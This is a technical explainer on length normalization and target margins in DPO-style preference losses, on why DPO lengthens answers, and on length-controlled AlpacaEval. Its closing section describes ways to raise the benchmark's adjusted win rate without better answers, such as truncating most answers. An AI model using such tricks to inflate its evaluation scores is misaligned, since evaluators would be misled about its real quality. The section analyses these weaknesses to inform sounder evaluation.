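# Length normalization and target margins in preference-optimization losses

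## How a preference loss turns likelihood into reward

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on prompts with two answers each, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. Training makes that answer more probable relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which needs a separate reward model and a reinforcement-learning stage. Researchers have since published many variants of DPO's loss function, the quantity that training minimizes.

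Two changes recur in those variants. Length normalization divides each answer's score by the number of tokens in the answer. A target margin subtracts a fixed number from the better answer's lead, so that a narrow lead still counts as insufficient. Models trained with DPO tend to write long answers, and supporters of length normalization say it corrects this. But much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, one of which adjusts its scores for length, so it is unclear whether the changes correct a real bias in training or mainly suit the benchmark. The effects of both changes are hard to judge without knowing where the formula they modify comes from.

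### Log-likelihoods and preference pairs

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer y, so the logarithm of that probability, the log-likelihood, is a sum over tokens:

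log π(y|x) = log π(y₁|x) + log π(y₂|x, y₁) + … 

Here π is the model (called the "policy" in reinforcement learning), and |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Each token's log-probability is zero or negative, so the sum falls as an answer gets longer. For example, a 100-token answer averaging −1.2 nats per token has a log-likelihood of −120, while a 200-token answer averaging −1.0 has a log-likelihood of −200, even though its tokens are likelier on average. Ordinary supervised training avoids this problem because its loss usually averages over tokens, as Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024) point out in *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*.

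A preference pair is a prompt with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l (the winner and the loser). To learn from such labels one needs some account of how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. It gives each answer a number r(x, y), its reward, and sets the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ at

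p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Only the difference in reward matters, so adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, and DPO depends on that.

### The derivation of DPO

In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model to the labels by minimizing −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w and r_l are the rewards of the preferred and the rejected answer. They then train the language model to maximize

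E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far the model being trained has drifted from the reference, by averaging log(π/π_ref) over answers sampled from the model being trained. A larger β penalizes this drift more strongly.

This problem has an exact solution. Write

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

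where Z(x), the partition function, is the sum over all possible answers that makes the probabilities add up to one. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give the short proof: the objective, divided by β, equals −KL(π ‖ π*) + log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is π*.

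Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, since it runs over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the equation for the reward instead of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Both answers in a pair share it, and it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model takes the difference. Putting the model in training, π_θ, in the place of π* leaves the DPO loss for one pair:

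−log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

The quantity β log(π_θ/π_ref) is the implicit reward, a score for an answer computed from the model's own log-likelihoods. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function equals some implicit reward up to a term that depends only on the prompt, so the substitution loses no generality. The argument does not involve the length of an answer. The log-ratio covers the whole answer, so it is a sum over tokens.

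### One loss with two changes in it

Most of the losses at issue fit a single template:

−log σ(r_w − r_l − γ).

Preference losses differ in how they define the reward r and in whether the margin γ is zero or positive. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) divides the reward by response length, adds a positive margin and drops the reference model. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula for LN-DPO, a more conservative version that keeps the reference model and only divides by length.

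| Loss | Reward r of an answer | Reference model | Margin γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β × summed log-ratio | yes | 0 |
| LN-DPO | β × log-ratio per token | yes | 0 |
| SimPO | β × log-likelihood per token | no | fixed, above 0 |

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) writes DPO and SimPO in similar notation, which makes it clear that they differ in three ways. Comparing their results is therefore not enough to determine which of these differences mattered.

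The gradient of the template, which determines how each training step moves the model's parameters, is

−σ(γ − (r_w − r_l)) · (∇r_w − ∇r_l).

The first factor is a weight between 0 and 1 that applies to the whole pair. It is near 1 when the model scores the rejected answer far above the preferred one and near 0 when the preferred answer has a large lead. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can make the model degenerate. The bracketed term raises the likelihood of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. With summed scores, ∇r equals β∇log π_θ(y|x). With averaged scores, it equals (β/|y|)∇log π_θ(y|x). The reference model is frozen, so it contributes nothing to ∇r and affects the update only through the weight.

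Dividing by length can reverse which answer scores higher. Suppose training has raised the log-likelihood of a 200-token preferred answer by 10 nats over the reference model, and that of a 100-token rejected answer by 8 nats. DPO compares these totals, so the preferred answer scores higher. LN-DPO compares the gains per token, which are 0.05 nats for the preferred answer and 0.08 for the rejected one, so it treats the pair as one the model still ranks incorrectly.

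Dividing by length also changes how hard training pushes each answer within a pair. DPO gives every token in both answers the same coefficient, while LN-DPO gives each token in the 100-token answer twice the coefficient of a token in the 200-token answer. Zhao, Winata and colleagues describe this as a discount on longer sequences and use it to explain why normalization curbs verbosity. The discount weakens the push towards length when the preferred answer is longer, but it also weakens the push away from length when the rejected answer is longer. The net effect therefore depends on how often the preferred answers in the data are longer, and by how much.

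If both answers have L tokens, an averaged loss with factor β is identical to a summed loss with factor β/L. Grinsztajn and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to summarize Reddit posts and tried five values of β for each loss. The best value was 0.1 for DPO and 3 for averaged DPO. For IPO, a related loss with a squared penalty, it was 0.01 summed and 0.3 averaged. Both ratios are 30, though the grid was coarse. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) reports that human-written summaries in the same dataset average 27 words, so a ratio of about 30 is roughly what would be expected from length alone. No single conversion exists for data with mixed lengths, because an averaged β of 3 acts like a summed β of 0.06 on a pair of 50-token answers and 0.006 on a pair of 500-token answers. An experiment that adds length normalization without adjusting β therefore mostly tests a change in the effective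 β.

### What the margin does

The margin γ is in units of reward, which depend on β, so dividing γ by β gives the target gap in units of log-likelihood. Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2.0 and 2.5 and a γ between 0.5 and 1.5, which puts the target gap between 0.2 and 0.75 nats per token. This means the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the preferred answer should be 1.2 to 2.1 times that in the rejected one. When scores are summed instead of averaged, the margin applies to the whole answer. With β at 0.1, a γ of 1 then corresponds to a total gap of 10 nats, which is large for a reply of 20 tokens but very small for one of 1,000.

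Meng and colleagues introduce the margin to ensure that the preferred answer's reward exceeds the other's by at least γ, but the formula has no hard cutoff there. A pair's weight is 0.5 when the reward difference equals γ, 0.27 when the difference is one unit larger, and 0.05 when it is three units larger. The weight never reaches zero. Training without a margin also continues after the preferred answer is ahead, because the curve for γ = 0 has the same shape and only sits further to the left. The margin gives more weight to pairs that are already ranked correctly, so a pair with a reward difference of 1 has weight 0.27 under γ = 0 and 0.50 under γ = 1.

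A logistic loss with a margin keeps pushing the preferred and rejected answers apart even after the gap between them reaches the target. Two older losses treat the target differently. In SLiC-HF, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues use a hinge, max(0, δ − log π(y_w|x) + log π(y_l|x)), with δ set to 1.0. Once the preferred answer's log-likelihood leads by δ, this term contributes no gradient, so δ is a threshold. IPO, from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, instead penalizes the squared distance between the difference in log-ratios and a fixed target of 1/(2τ), where τ plays the role of β. At τ = 0.1 the target is 5 nats, and the loss pulls back a pair that overshoots it.

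Meng and colleagues note that their margin, γ, has the same form as the home-advantage term in extensions of the Bradley-Terry model for sport. The analogy is loose because the home side is known before the match, whereas here the advantage always goes to whichever answer the rater rejected. With equal rewards and γ = 1, the formula gives each of the two possible verdicts a probability of 0.27, so the probabilities do not add up to one. The margin therefore makes more sense as a training device than as part of a description of raters.

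### The optimal policy after normalization

The derivation of DPO yields a summed log-ratio. Dividing that sum by length gives a loss that no longer leads to the policy π* that solves the KL-regularized problem.

Grinsztajn and colleagues worked out which policy takes its place. Their construction replaces each answer's probability under the reference model with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. It then applies the usual reweighting by exp(r/β), and finally undoes the first step. The result is the averaged loss, with a reward of (β/|y|) log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Rearranged, this says

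log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = |y| · (r(x, y)/β − c(x)),

with c(x) a constant for each prompt. In the original solution two answers with equal reward gain equally over the reference model. Here the gain scales with length. If the bracket is 0.05 for both, a 100-token answer gains 5 nats and a 200-token answer gains 10. If the bracket is negative, the longer answer loses more. This is the ordinary optimum for a reward that measures quality per token and then multiplies by the number of tokens, which is an odd thing to find under the name of length normalization. The construction is sound mathematics, but the motive for it is a wish for length-invariance, and nothing in the original objective calls for it. SimPO has no reference model in its loss, so it does not solve a problem of this kind at all. Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate and varied data to keep the model near its starting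 point.

A normalized loss gives up a guarantee that DPO has for the true preference probabilities, but this may matter little because finite data already undermine that guarantee. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider two answers of which raters always prefer the same one. The Bradley-Terry model can match a preference probability of 1 only with an infinite reward difference, so the optimal policy gives the other answer a probability of zero at any value of β. Real datasets often look like this, because a handful of labels can easily be unanimous even if only 80 percent of raters would prefer the answer. The KL term then stops restraining the model, and practitioners rely on stopping training early. Experiments are needed to show whether normalization is worth giving up the guarantee.

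### Where the two ideas came from

Dividing log-likelihood by length is a long-standing practice in machine translation. Translation systems use beam search, which extends a fixed number of partial candidates token by token, and summed log-likelihood favours candidates that stop early. Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, trace the division to 2013 work on audio chords. They found that without it, a Russian–English system with 1,000 candidates produced translations that came to 31 percent of the correct length, and 37.3 percent of them were empty. Dividing by length raised the figure to 102 percent of the correct length. They still found it strange to change the scoring without changing training to match.

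*BRIO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) made that change for summarization. Its loss ranks candidate summaries by length-normalized log-likelihood, with a hinge margin that grows with the difference in rank. It therefore combined SimPO's two ingredients, length normalization and a margin, two years before SimPO. *RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) applied the normalized score to human preferences and dropped the margin, because results were good without it and tuning it took time. SLiC-HF used a margin but summed the log-likelihoods instead of normalizing them by length. All three methods add a supervised term, which SimPO leaves out, to maintain the likelihood of a good answer.

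It is less clear whether IPO uses length normalization. The IPO paper reports tests on toy problems without language models and does not discuss averaging, but Grinsztajn and colleagues found that the widely used Hugging Face implementation averages. Results labelled "IPO" may therefore come from a length-normalized loss.

Length normalization is borrowed from machine translation, where beam search divides summed log-likelihood by length because the undivided sum makes outputs too short. Puzzlingly, the same division is proposed in preference training to stop outputs from growing too long.

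## Why models trained with DPO write longer answers

DPO can lengthen a model's answers far more than its training data would suggest. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) measured this on two sets of human preferences. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH), preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a difference of about 5 percent. In TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2, a difference of about 8 percent. But after DPO, Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, wrote answers about twice as long on average as those in the data. Lower values of β gave longer answers.

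On HH, with β at 0.1, answers grew to almost twice the length of the starting model's within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate, meaning the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's own, peaked at the same point, even though answers kept getting longer and the model kept drifting from the reference model.

Newer models also write longer answers after DPO. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, trained two of them on MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons by human raters. DPO lengthened the average answer of Qwen2.5-0.5B from 289 to 385 tokens and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 310 to 378. The raters strongly favoured length, choosing the longer answer about 73 percent of the time when it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other.

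Raters may prefer longer answers because those answers are better, so the preference is not necessarily a bias. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the labels alone are not enough to tell whether it is. A model in which length improves answers and a model in which all raters share a taste for length can predict exactly the same votes, so someone has to decide how much of the preference counts as quality.

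DPO does not always lengthen answers. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers averaged 421 tokens before DPO and 422 after it. They attribute the lack of change to the preference training the model had already had. DPO can also shorten answers when the preferred answers in its training data are short. In one such case, reported in *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), the average fell from 28 words to 15.

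### A price per token

The remedy that Park and colleagues propose, R-DPO, goes back to the RLHF objective and subtracts a fixed price α for every token:

E[r(x, y) − α|y|] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Repeating the derivation of DPO from this objective gives the loss

−log σ( r_w − r_l + α(|y_w| − |y_l|) ),

where r_w and r_l are DPO's usual implicit rewards. The extra term acts as a margin that differs from pair to pair. With α at 0.01, a preferred answer that is 200 tokens longer starts with a lead of 2, so at equal rewards the pair's weight in the gradient falls from 0.50 to 0.12. If the preferred answer is 200 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.88. Unlike length normalization, R-DPO still solves a KL-regularized problem exactly, because the penalty is simply part of the reward.

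With α at 0.01 on HH and 0.05 on TL;DR, answers stayed much closer in length to the starting model's. At the same β, the penalty raised GPT-4 win rates slightly on HH and lowered them slightly on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant. The reported gain of up to 20 percent comes from comparing runs with answers of equal length. In that comparison, R-DPO with a low β beat plain DPO with β at 0.5, which had kept its answers short. The penalty is therefore a better way to limit length than a high β, which restrains every kind of change in the model. In a two-epoch run on HH, R-DPO also finished with a higher win rate than DPO and answers about half as long, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers when judging.

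Later results are more mixed, and much depends on α:

- Park and colleagues themselves found only a small effect on Phi-2, a 2.7B model, where the average length fell from 276 to 269.
- *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) applied R-DPO to repeated rounds of DPO. The best α reduced the average length from 1,709 to 1,613.
- In the MultiPref experiments, an α of 0.005 removed 77 percent of DPO's lengthening in the smaller model and 89 percent in the larger one. But the implicit reward then predicted raters' choices less well when the two answers differed greatly in length, which Ferrara and colleagues read as a new bias towards short answers.
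- An α of 0.02 on the same data cut the average answer to 138 tokens and raised the share of answers with Markdown formatting to 70 percent, above DPO's level.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes this last effect as a general pattern, in which correcting one bias redirects training towards another. The penalty also does not prevent overtraining. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that win rates on TL;DR still declined once the model had drifted far enough from the reference. When it had drifted only a little, R-DPO did worse than plain DPO.

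### The sum over unequal lengths

Lu and colleagues argue that part of the problem comes from the loss itself, because summing over tokens makes DPO overestimate the reward difference when the preferred answer is longer and underestimate it when the preferred answer is shorter.

If a preferred answer has 300 tokens, a rejected one has 100, and every token in both has a log-ratio of +0.02 nats, the log-ratios sum to 6 and 2 nats. With β at 0.1, the rewards are 0.6 and 0.2, so the difference is +0.4 and the Bradley-Terry probability of the preferred answer is 0.60, although the two answers have the same log-ratio per token. Lu and colleagues describe this effect. If every token has a log-ratio of −0.02 instead, the rewards are −0.6 and −0.2, the difference is −0.4 and the probability is 0.40, so reward grows with length only when the log-ratios are positive.

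The log-likelihoods in beam search are never positive, whereas DPO's log-ratios can have either sign. This difference explains why machine translation and preference training seem to need the same division by length for opposite reasons.

The implicit rewards of the training answers are usually negative. *From r to Q* (2024) reports that when developers first fine-tune the model on example answers, as is common, the implicit rewards of both the preferred and the rejected answers decline during DPO while the gap between them widens. Without this fine-tuning, the rewards of preferred answers stayed above zero. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues explain the decline by noting that if the reference model has learned from the preferred answers, those answers resemble its own samples. The average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over samples from the reference model is −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which is never positive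 and falls as the trained model moves away from the reference model.

The decline can be large. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 HH pairs. Between the first epoch and the thousandth, the average log-likelihood fell from −247 to −308 for preferred answers and from −259 to −437 for rejected ones. A thousand passes over 100 pairs is extreme overfitting, but log-likelihoods also fell in the other results.

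In the usual setup, the sum counts against a long preferred answer, the reverse of the diagnosis by Lu and colleagues. The sum can still encourage length through the weight the gradient gives each pair. In the example with log-ratios of −0.02, the pair looks incorrectly ranked and has a weight of 0.60. If the labels are swapped so that the 100-token answer is preferred, the weight is 0.40. The pair that favours the longer answer therefore gets 1.5 times the weight. With log-ratios of +0.02, the two weights are reversed, so an overestimated reward reduces a pair's influence, whereas Lu and colleagues say it increases it. They are right that a longer answer adds more token gradients, but it does so whether it is preferred or rejected.

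### Comparing equal numbers of tokens

Their method, SamPO, draws tokens at random from the longer answer until it has as many as the shorter one, and sums only those. In the example it compares 100 tokens with 100 tokens, so the difference is zero for either sign. Averaged over the random draws, the reward difference is

β · min(|y_w|, |y_l|) · (mean log-ratio of y_w − mean log-ratio of y_l).

SamPO therefore makes the same per-token comparison as LN-DPO, but with an effective β that grows with the length of the shorter answer.

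To test the diagnosis, Lu and colleagues took two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of model-written answers rated by GPT-4. The preferred answer is always longer in one subset and always shorter in the other. They trained Tulu 2 13B on each subset and on the full data, and averaged its scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. Before this training, the model averaged 49.7.

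| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Preferred answer always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| Full data | 52.0 | 52.8 |

The two subsets differ in what a model learns from their labels as well as in how length affects the loss, so comparing the rows proves little. Comparing the columns is more informative because both methods used the same data. On pairs with shorter preferred answers, DPO damaged the model and SamPO did not. A possible reason is that when training lowers the probability of every token by the same factor, the longer rejected answer has the more negative total log-ratio, so the preferred answer's lead grows. DPO can therefore reduce its loss by making the model less likely to produce either answer. SamPO compares equal numbers of tokens, so a uniform decline cancels out.

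The effect on answer length is much less consistent. The first three rows below are from Lu and colleagues and the last two from Ferrara and colleagues. All figures are average tokens per answer.

| Model and training data | Before | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 13B, UltraFeedback | 262 | 372 | 339 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, UltraFeedback | 421 | 422 | 375 |
| Pythia 2.8B, TL;DR | not given | 54 | 70 |
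| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MultiPref | 289 | 385 | 421 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MultiPref | 310 | 378 | 383 |

SamPO's answers were shorter than DPO's in two cases, longer in two and about the same length in one. On HH, Lu and colleagues report 113 tokens for SamPO and 250 for DPO, but they capped answers at 256 tokens, so most of DPO's answers must have reached that limit. SamPO can also shorten answers too much. When the preferred answers were short in *Style-Debiased DPO*, SamPO's answers fell to 2 words, compared with 15 for DPO. Equalizing the token counts evidently does not cancel a preference for long or short answers in the labels.

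SamPO has done better on answer quality than on controlling length. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers with those of GPT-4, Llama 3 8B Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 32.0 percent with SamPO and 23.2 percent with DPO. The raw win rate was also higher with SamPO, at 29.0 percent against 23.3, even though its answers were shorter, so the benchmark's length adjustment cannot account for the whole gain. Human raters found 78 percent of a 72B model's answers acceptable when it was trained with SamPO and 72 percent when it was trained with DPO.

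It is less clear that these gains come from SamPO removing the effect of length. Lu and colleagues also tried averaging each answer's log-ratios and multiplying by the mean length of the two answers, which makes the same per-token comparison without random sampling. On Tulu 2, this method produced shorter answers than SamPO, at 283 tokens, but its length-controlled win rate was 14.5 percent, compared with 17.6 for SamPO and 15.0 for DPO.

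### Rewards on the model's own answers

Park and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the implicit reward of their trained models. This reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's own answers, but length explained 30 to 46 percent of its variance on answers sampled from the trained model. They conclude that DPO learns a reward that looks unbiased on the dataset but extrapolates badly to longer answers.

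Part of that correlation would appear even if the model had learned no preference for length. At each position, the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over next tokens drawn from π_θ is a KL divergence, so it is never negative. The running total therefore tends to rise with every token on the model's own samples. An average of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 2 nats after 100 tokens and 6 after 300. This argument does not apply to the dataset's answers, where the total often falls. The two measurements may differ largely because their answers come from different sources. That would also explain why R-DPO models, whose answers stayed short, showed the same correlation on their own samples.

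A plot in *LaSeR* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) supports this reading. They sampled 32 solutions to one problem from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and tracked the implicit reward as it accumulated token by token. It rose over every solution, correct or not, and longer solutions tended to end with higher totals. Length-biased preference labels cannot be the cause, because the model, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, was trained from Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning without preference pairs. Yang and colleagues warn against ranking solutions by their totals, since wrong solutions are usually longer.

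The stronger evidence for extrapolation is that a length difference of about 5 percent in the data became a doubling of length in the output. DPO's loss permits this because it constrains only the relative probabilities of the two answers in a pair. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues give a small example with three possible answers and two contradictory labels, one preferring y₁ over y₂ and the other y₂ over y₁. The loss is equally low whether the model splits its probability between y₁ and y₂ or gives all of it to y₃, which no rater has seen. When training lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, as it usually does, the lost probability has to go to other answers.

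That argument does not imply that the other answers will be long, but a small drop in the probability of stopping is enough to make them long. Suppose a model stops after each token with probability 1/80, which gives an average length of 80 tokens. Halving that probability doubles the average length but lowers the log-probability of the end marker by only 0.69 nats. Pairs with a shorter rejected answer cause such a drop, because training lowers the probability of every token in the rejected answer, including its end marker.

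Model size may matter too. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that length explained more of the implicit reward in a 1B model than in 2.8B and 6.9B models. It also explained more when the model had stayed close to the reference. They suggest that models with little capacity rely on simple features such as length. But their regressions also used the models' own samples, so the accumulation of log-ratios affects these figures too.

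### Which remedy acts on which source

Answers can therefore lengthen for three separate reasons, and the remedies differ in which of them they address.

| Source | How it lengthens answers | Remedies that act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Raters or judge models choose longer answers | relabelling, a bias term for raters, R-DPO |
| Summing | Unequal token counts distort rewards and weights | SamPO, length normalization |
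| Extrapolation | The model moves to lengths that the data do not cover | labelling fresh samples, R-DPO, a higher β |

Labels from a model can favour longer answers, just as human labels can. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared DPO on preference labels from GPT-4o with DPO on labels from a rule that always prefers the larger model's answer. The GPT-4o labels led to answers about 200 characters longer than the rule's labels did.

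Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, correct for length in the preference labels and leave the loss unchanged. Their method, DICE, samples 16 answers per prompt from a model already trained with DPO. It labels the answer with the highest implicit reward as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected, then runs DPO again on these pairs. With the plain implicit reward, preferred answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones, as one would expect from a reward summed over tokens the model itself generated. Subtracting 0.023 from the reward for each character made preferred answers 21 characters shorter on average. Chen and colleagues searched for the penalty that best balanced the lengths, so they did not have to tune it on a benchmark.

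After one round with Zephyr 7B, the results on AlpacaEval 2 were as follows:

| Penalty per character | Average length | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,570 | 15.4 | 13.3 |
| 0.023 | 2,109 | 19.3 | 18.9 |
| 0.046 | 876 | 9.1 | 14.4 |

The balanced labels improved both the raw and length-controlled win rates, so the gain here was not just an effect of the length adjustment. When half of the training pairs came from the original UltraFeedback data, the same penalty raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.9 to 19.0 percent but lowered the raw rate from 19.1 to 17.7 percent. Doubling the penalty made answers too short and lowered both rates compared with the balanced labels.

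BA-DPO, from Ferrara and colleagues, instead adds to the loss a learned term that captures the raters' shared preference for longer answers. On MultiPref, it removed about half of the length increase caused by DPO. Its implicit reward did not favour short answers, whereas R-DPO's did.

Some accounts mix up the sources of verbosity. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes it to preferred answers that are systematically longer, but names SimPO's length normalization as the direct remedy. Normalization weakens the push towards those answers, but if raters keep choosing longer answers, a normalized loss still makes those answers more likely and stopping early less likely.

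## Length-controlled AlpacaEval and how far it can be gamed

Most of the evidence for length normalization and target margins comes from AlpacaEval 2. The benchmark has 805 prompts, picked to resemble what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early open chat model. The tested model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every prompt. GPT-4 Turbo also judges each pair of answers by estimating the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities. A raw win rate of 40 percent has a standard error of up to 1.7 points, so a gap of a point or two is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

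AlpacaEval's designers randomized the order of the two answers but at first did nothing about length, because human raters had shown a similar preference for long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, explain that once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, models could exploit the judge's preference further than they probably could with people. They therefore estimate what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's.

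### The regression

Dubois and colleagues model the judge's verdict on prompt x with a logistic regression:

P(judge prefers m to b) = σ( θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

Here m is the tested model and b the baseline, and the formula has three terms:

- θ_m − θ_b is the model term, the general difference in quality between the two.
- φ · tanh(Δ/s) is the length term. Δ is the length of m's answer minus the length of b's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length sways the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so the first extra paragraph counts for more than the tenth.
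- (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x is the instruction term. γ_x measures how hard prompt x is for the baseline, which may be better at code than at poetry, for example.

(This γ has nothing to do with the target margin.) The length-controlled (LC) win rate then takes three steps:

1. Fit one regression to all models on the leaderboard, with ψ_m − ψ_b fixed at 1, to estimate γ_x for each of the 805 prompts.
2. Keep those values and fit θ, φ and ψ separately for each model, using its own 805 verdicts. New entries therefore leave older scores unchanged.
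3. Set the length term to zero and average the predictions over the prompts:

LC win rate = 100 · mean over x of σ( θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

Suppose that for one prompt the model and instruction terms add to −0.5, φ is 0.8, and the tested model's answer is longer by one standard deviation. The length term is then 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, and the predicted chance of winning is 53 percent, compared with 38 percent without the length term.

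The adjustment also usually raises the scores of models whose answers are shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's, which average 2,049 characters. In March 2024 it raised the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, from 15.8 to 30.2 percent. It lowered a Mistral model trained with DPO, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, from 34.9 to 30.0 percent.

### How well the adjustment works

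To test the adjustment, Dubois and colleagues asked models to answer either in as much detail as possible or as concisely as possible. The table gives the win rates in percent.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: LC | Default: raw | Default: LC | Verbose: raw | Verbose: LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
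| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

The baseline could gain 14 points in raw win rate by writing more, but less than 2 points in length-controlled (LC) win rate. Length control almost removes the effect for Mixtral, but the verbose prompt still adds 5 points to Claude 2.1's LC win rate. Some of the remaining gain may reflect a real difference in quality, because a very concise answer can leave out things the user needed.

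The other test compares the benchmark with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.94 for the raw win rate and 0.98 for the LC win rate. The improvement is not quite significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.07).

Other groups found lower correlations for the LC win rate. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.92 on 20 leading models, and *Auto-Arena* (2024) reports 0.82 on nine. High correlations are easier to reach when the models range from Alpaca 7B to GPT-4. Papers on preference losses usually compare two versions of the same small model, which are much closer in quality, and these correlations do not test that case.

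Removing the effect of length improves agreement with human voters, even though they also like long answers. This is probably because judge models have a stronger bias toward length than people do. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of spoken dialogue, measured a length bias of 17.3 percent in judge models and 12.9 percent in people. But the LC win rate removes the whole effect of length, including the part that people share, so it overcorrects if some of that part reflects useful detail.

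### Ways to raise the score without better answers

Dubois and colleagues anticipated that a developer could game their metric by cutting a model's answers to a few characters, except those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression would attribute the losses to length and predict a high win rate at equal length. When they did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7 percent but the LC win rate was 25.9 percent. They then added a mild penalty on the length coefficient φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model term first. This lowered the LC win rate to 12.2 percent, still more than three times the raw rate.

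Ordinary changes in length can also change the score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to obey word limits, then varied how strict the limits were. The LC win rate ranged from about 23 to 29 percent without any change to the model's weights. That difference is about as large as the gain DICE got from balancing the lengths in its preference labels, but the low end may reflect answers too short to be useful. The model scored 26.5 percent with no limit, so the best limit raised the score by about 2.5 points.

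The regression has a further weakness when a model's answers are nearly always longer than the baseline's. Estimating the effect of length requires both long and short answers from the same model, a condition statisticians call positivity. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that AlpacaEval never checks this condition. If nearly every answer is more than two standard deviations longer than the baseline's, tanh(Δ/s) is close to 1 on every prompt. The length term is then effectively constant, so no data can separate it from the model term. Because φ is penalized, most of the advantage will be attributed to the model term and remain in the LC win rate.

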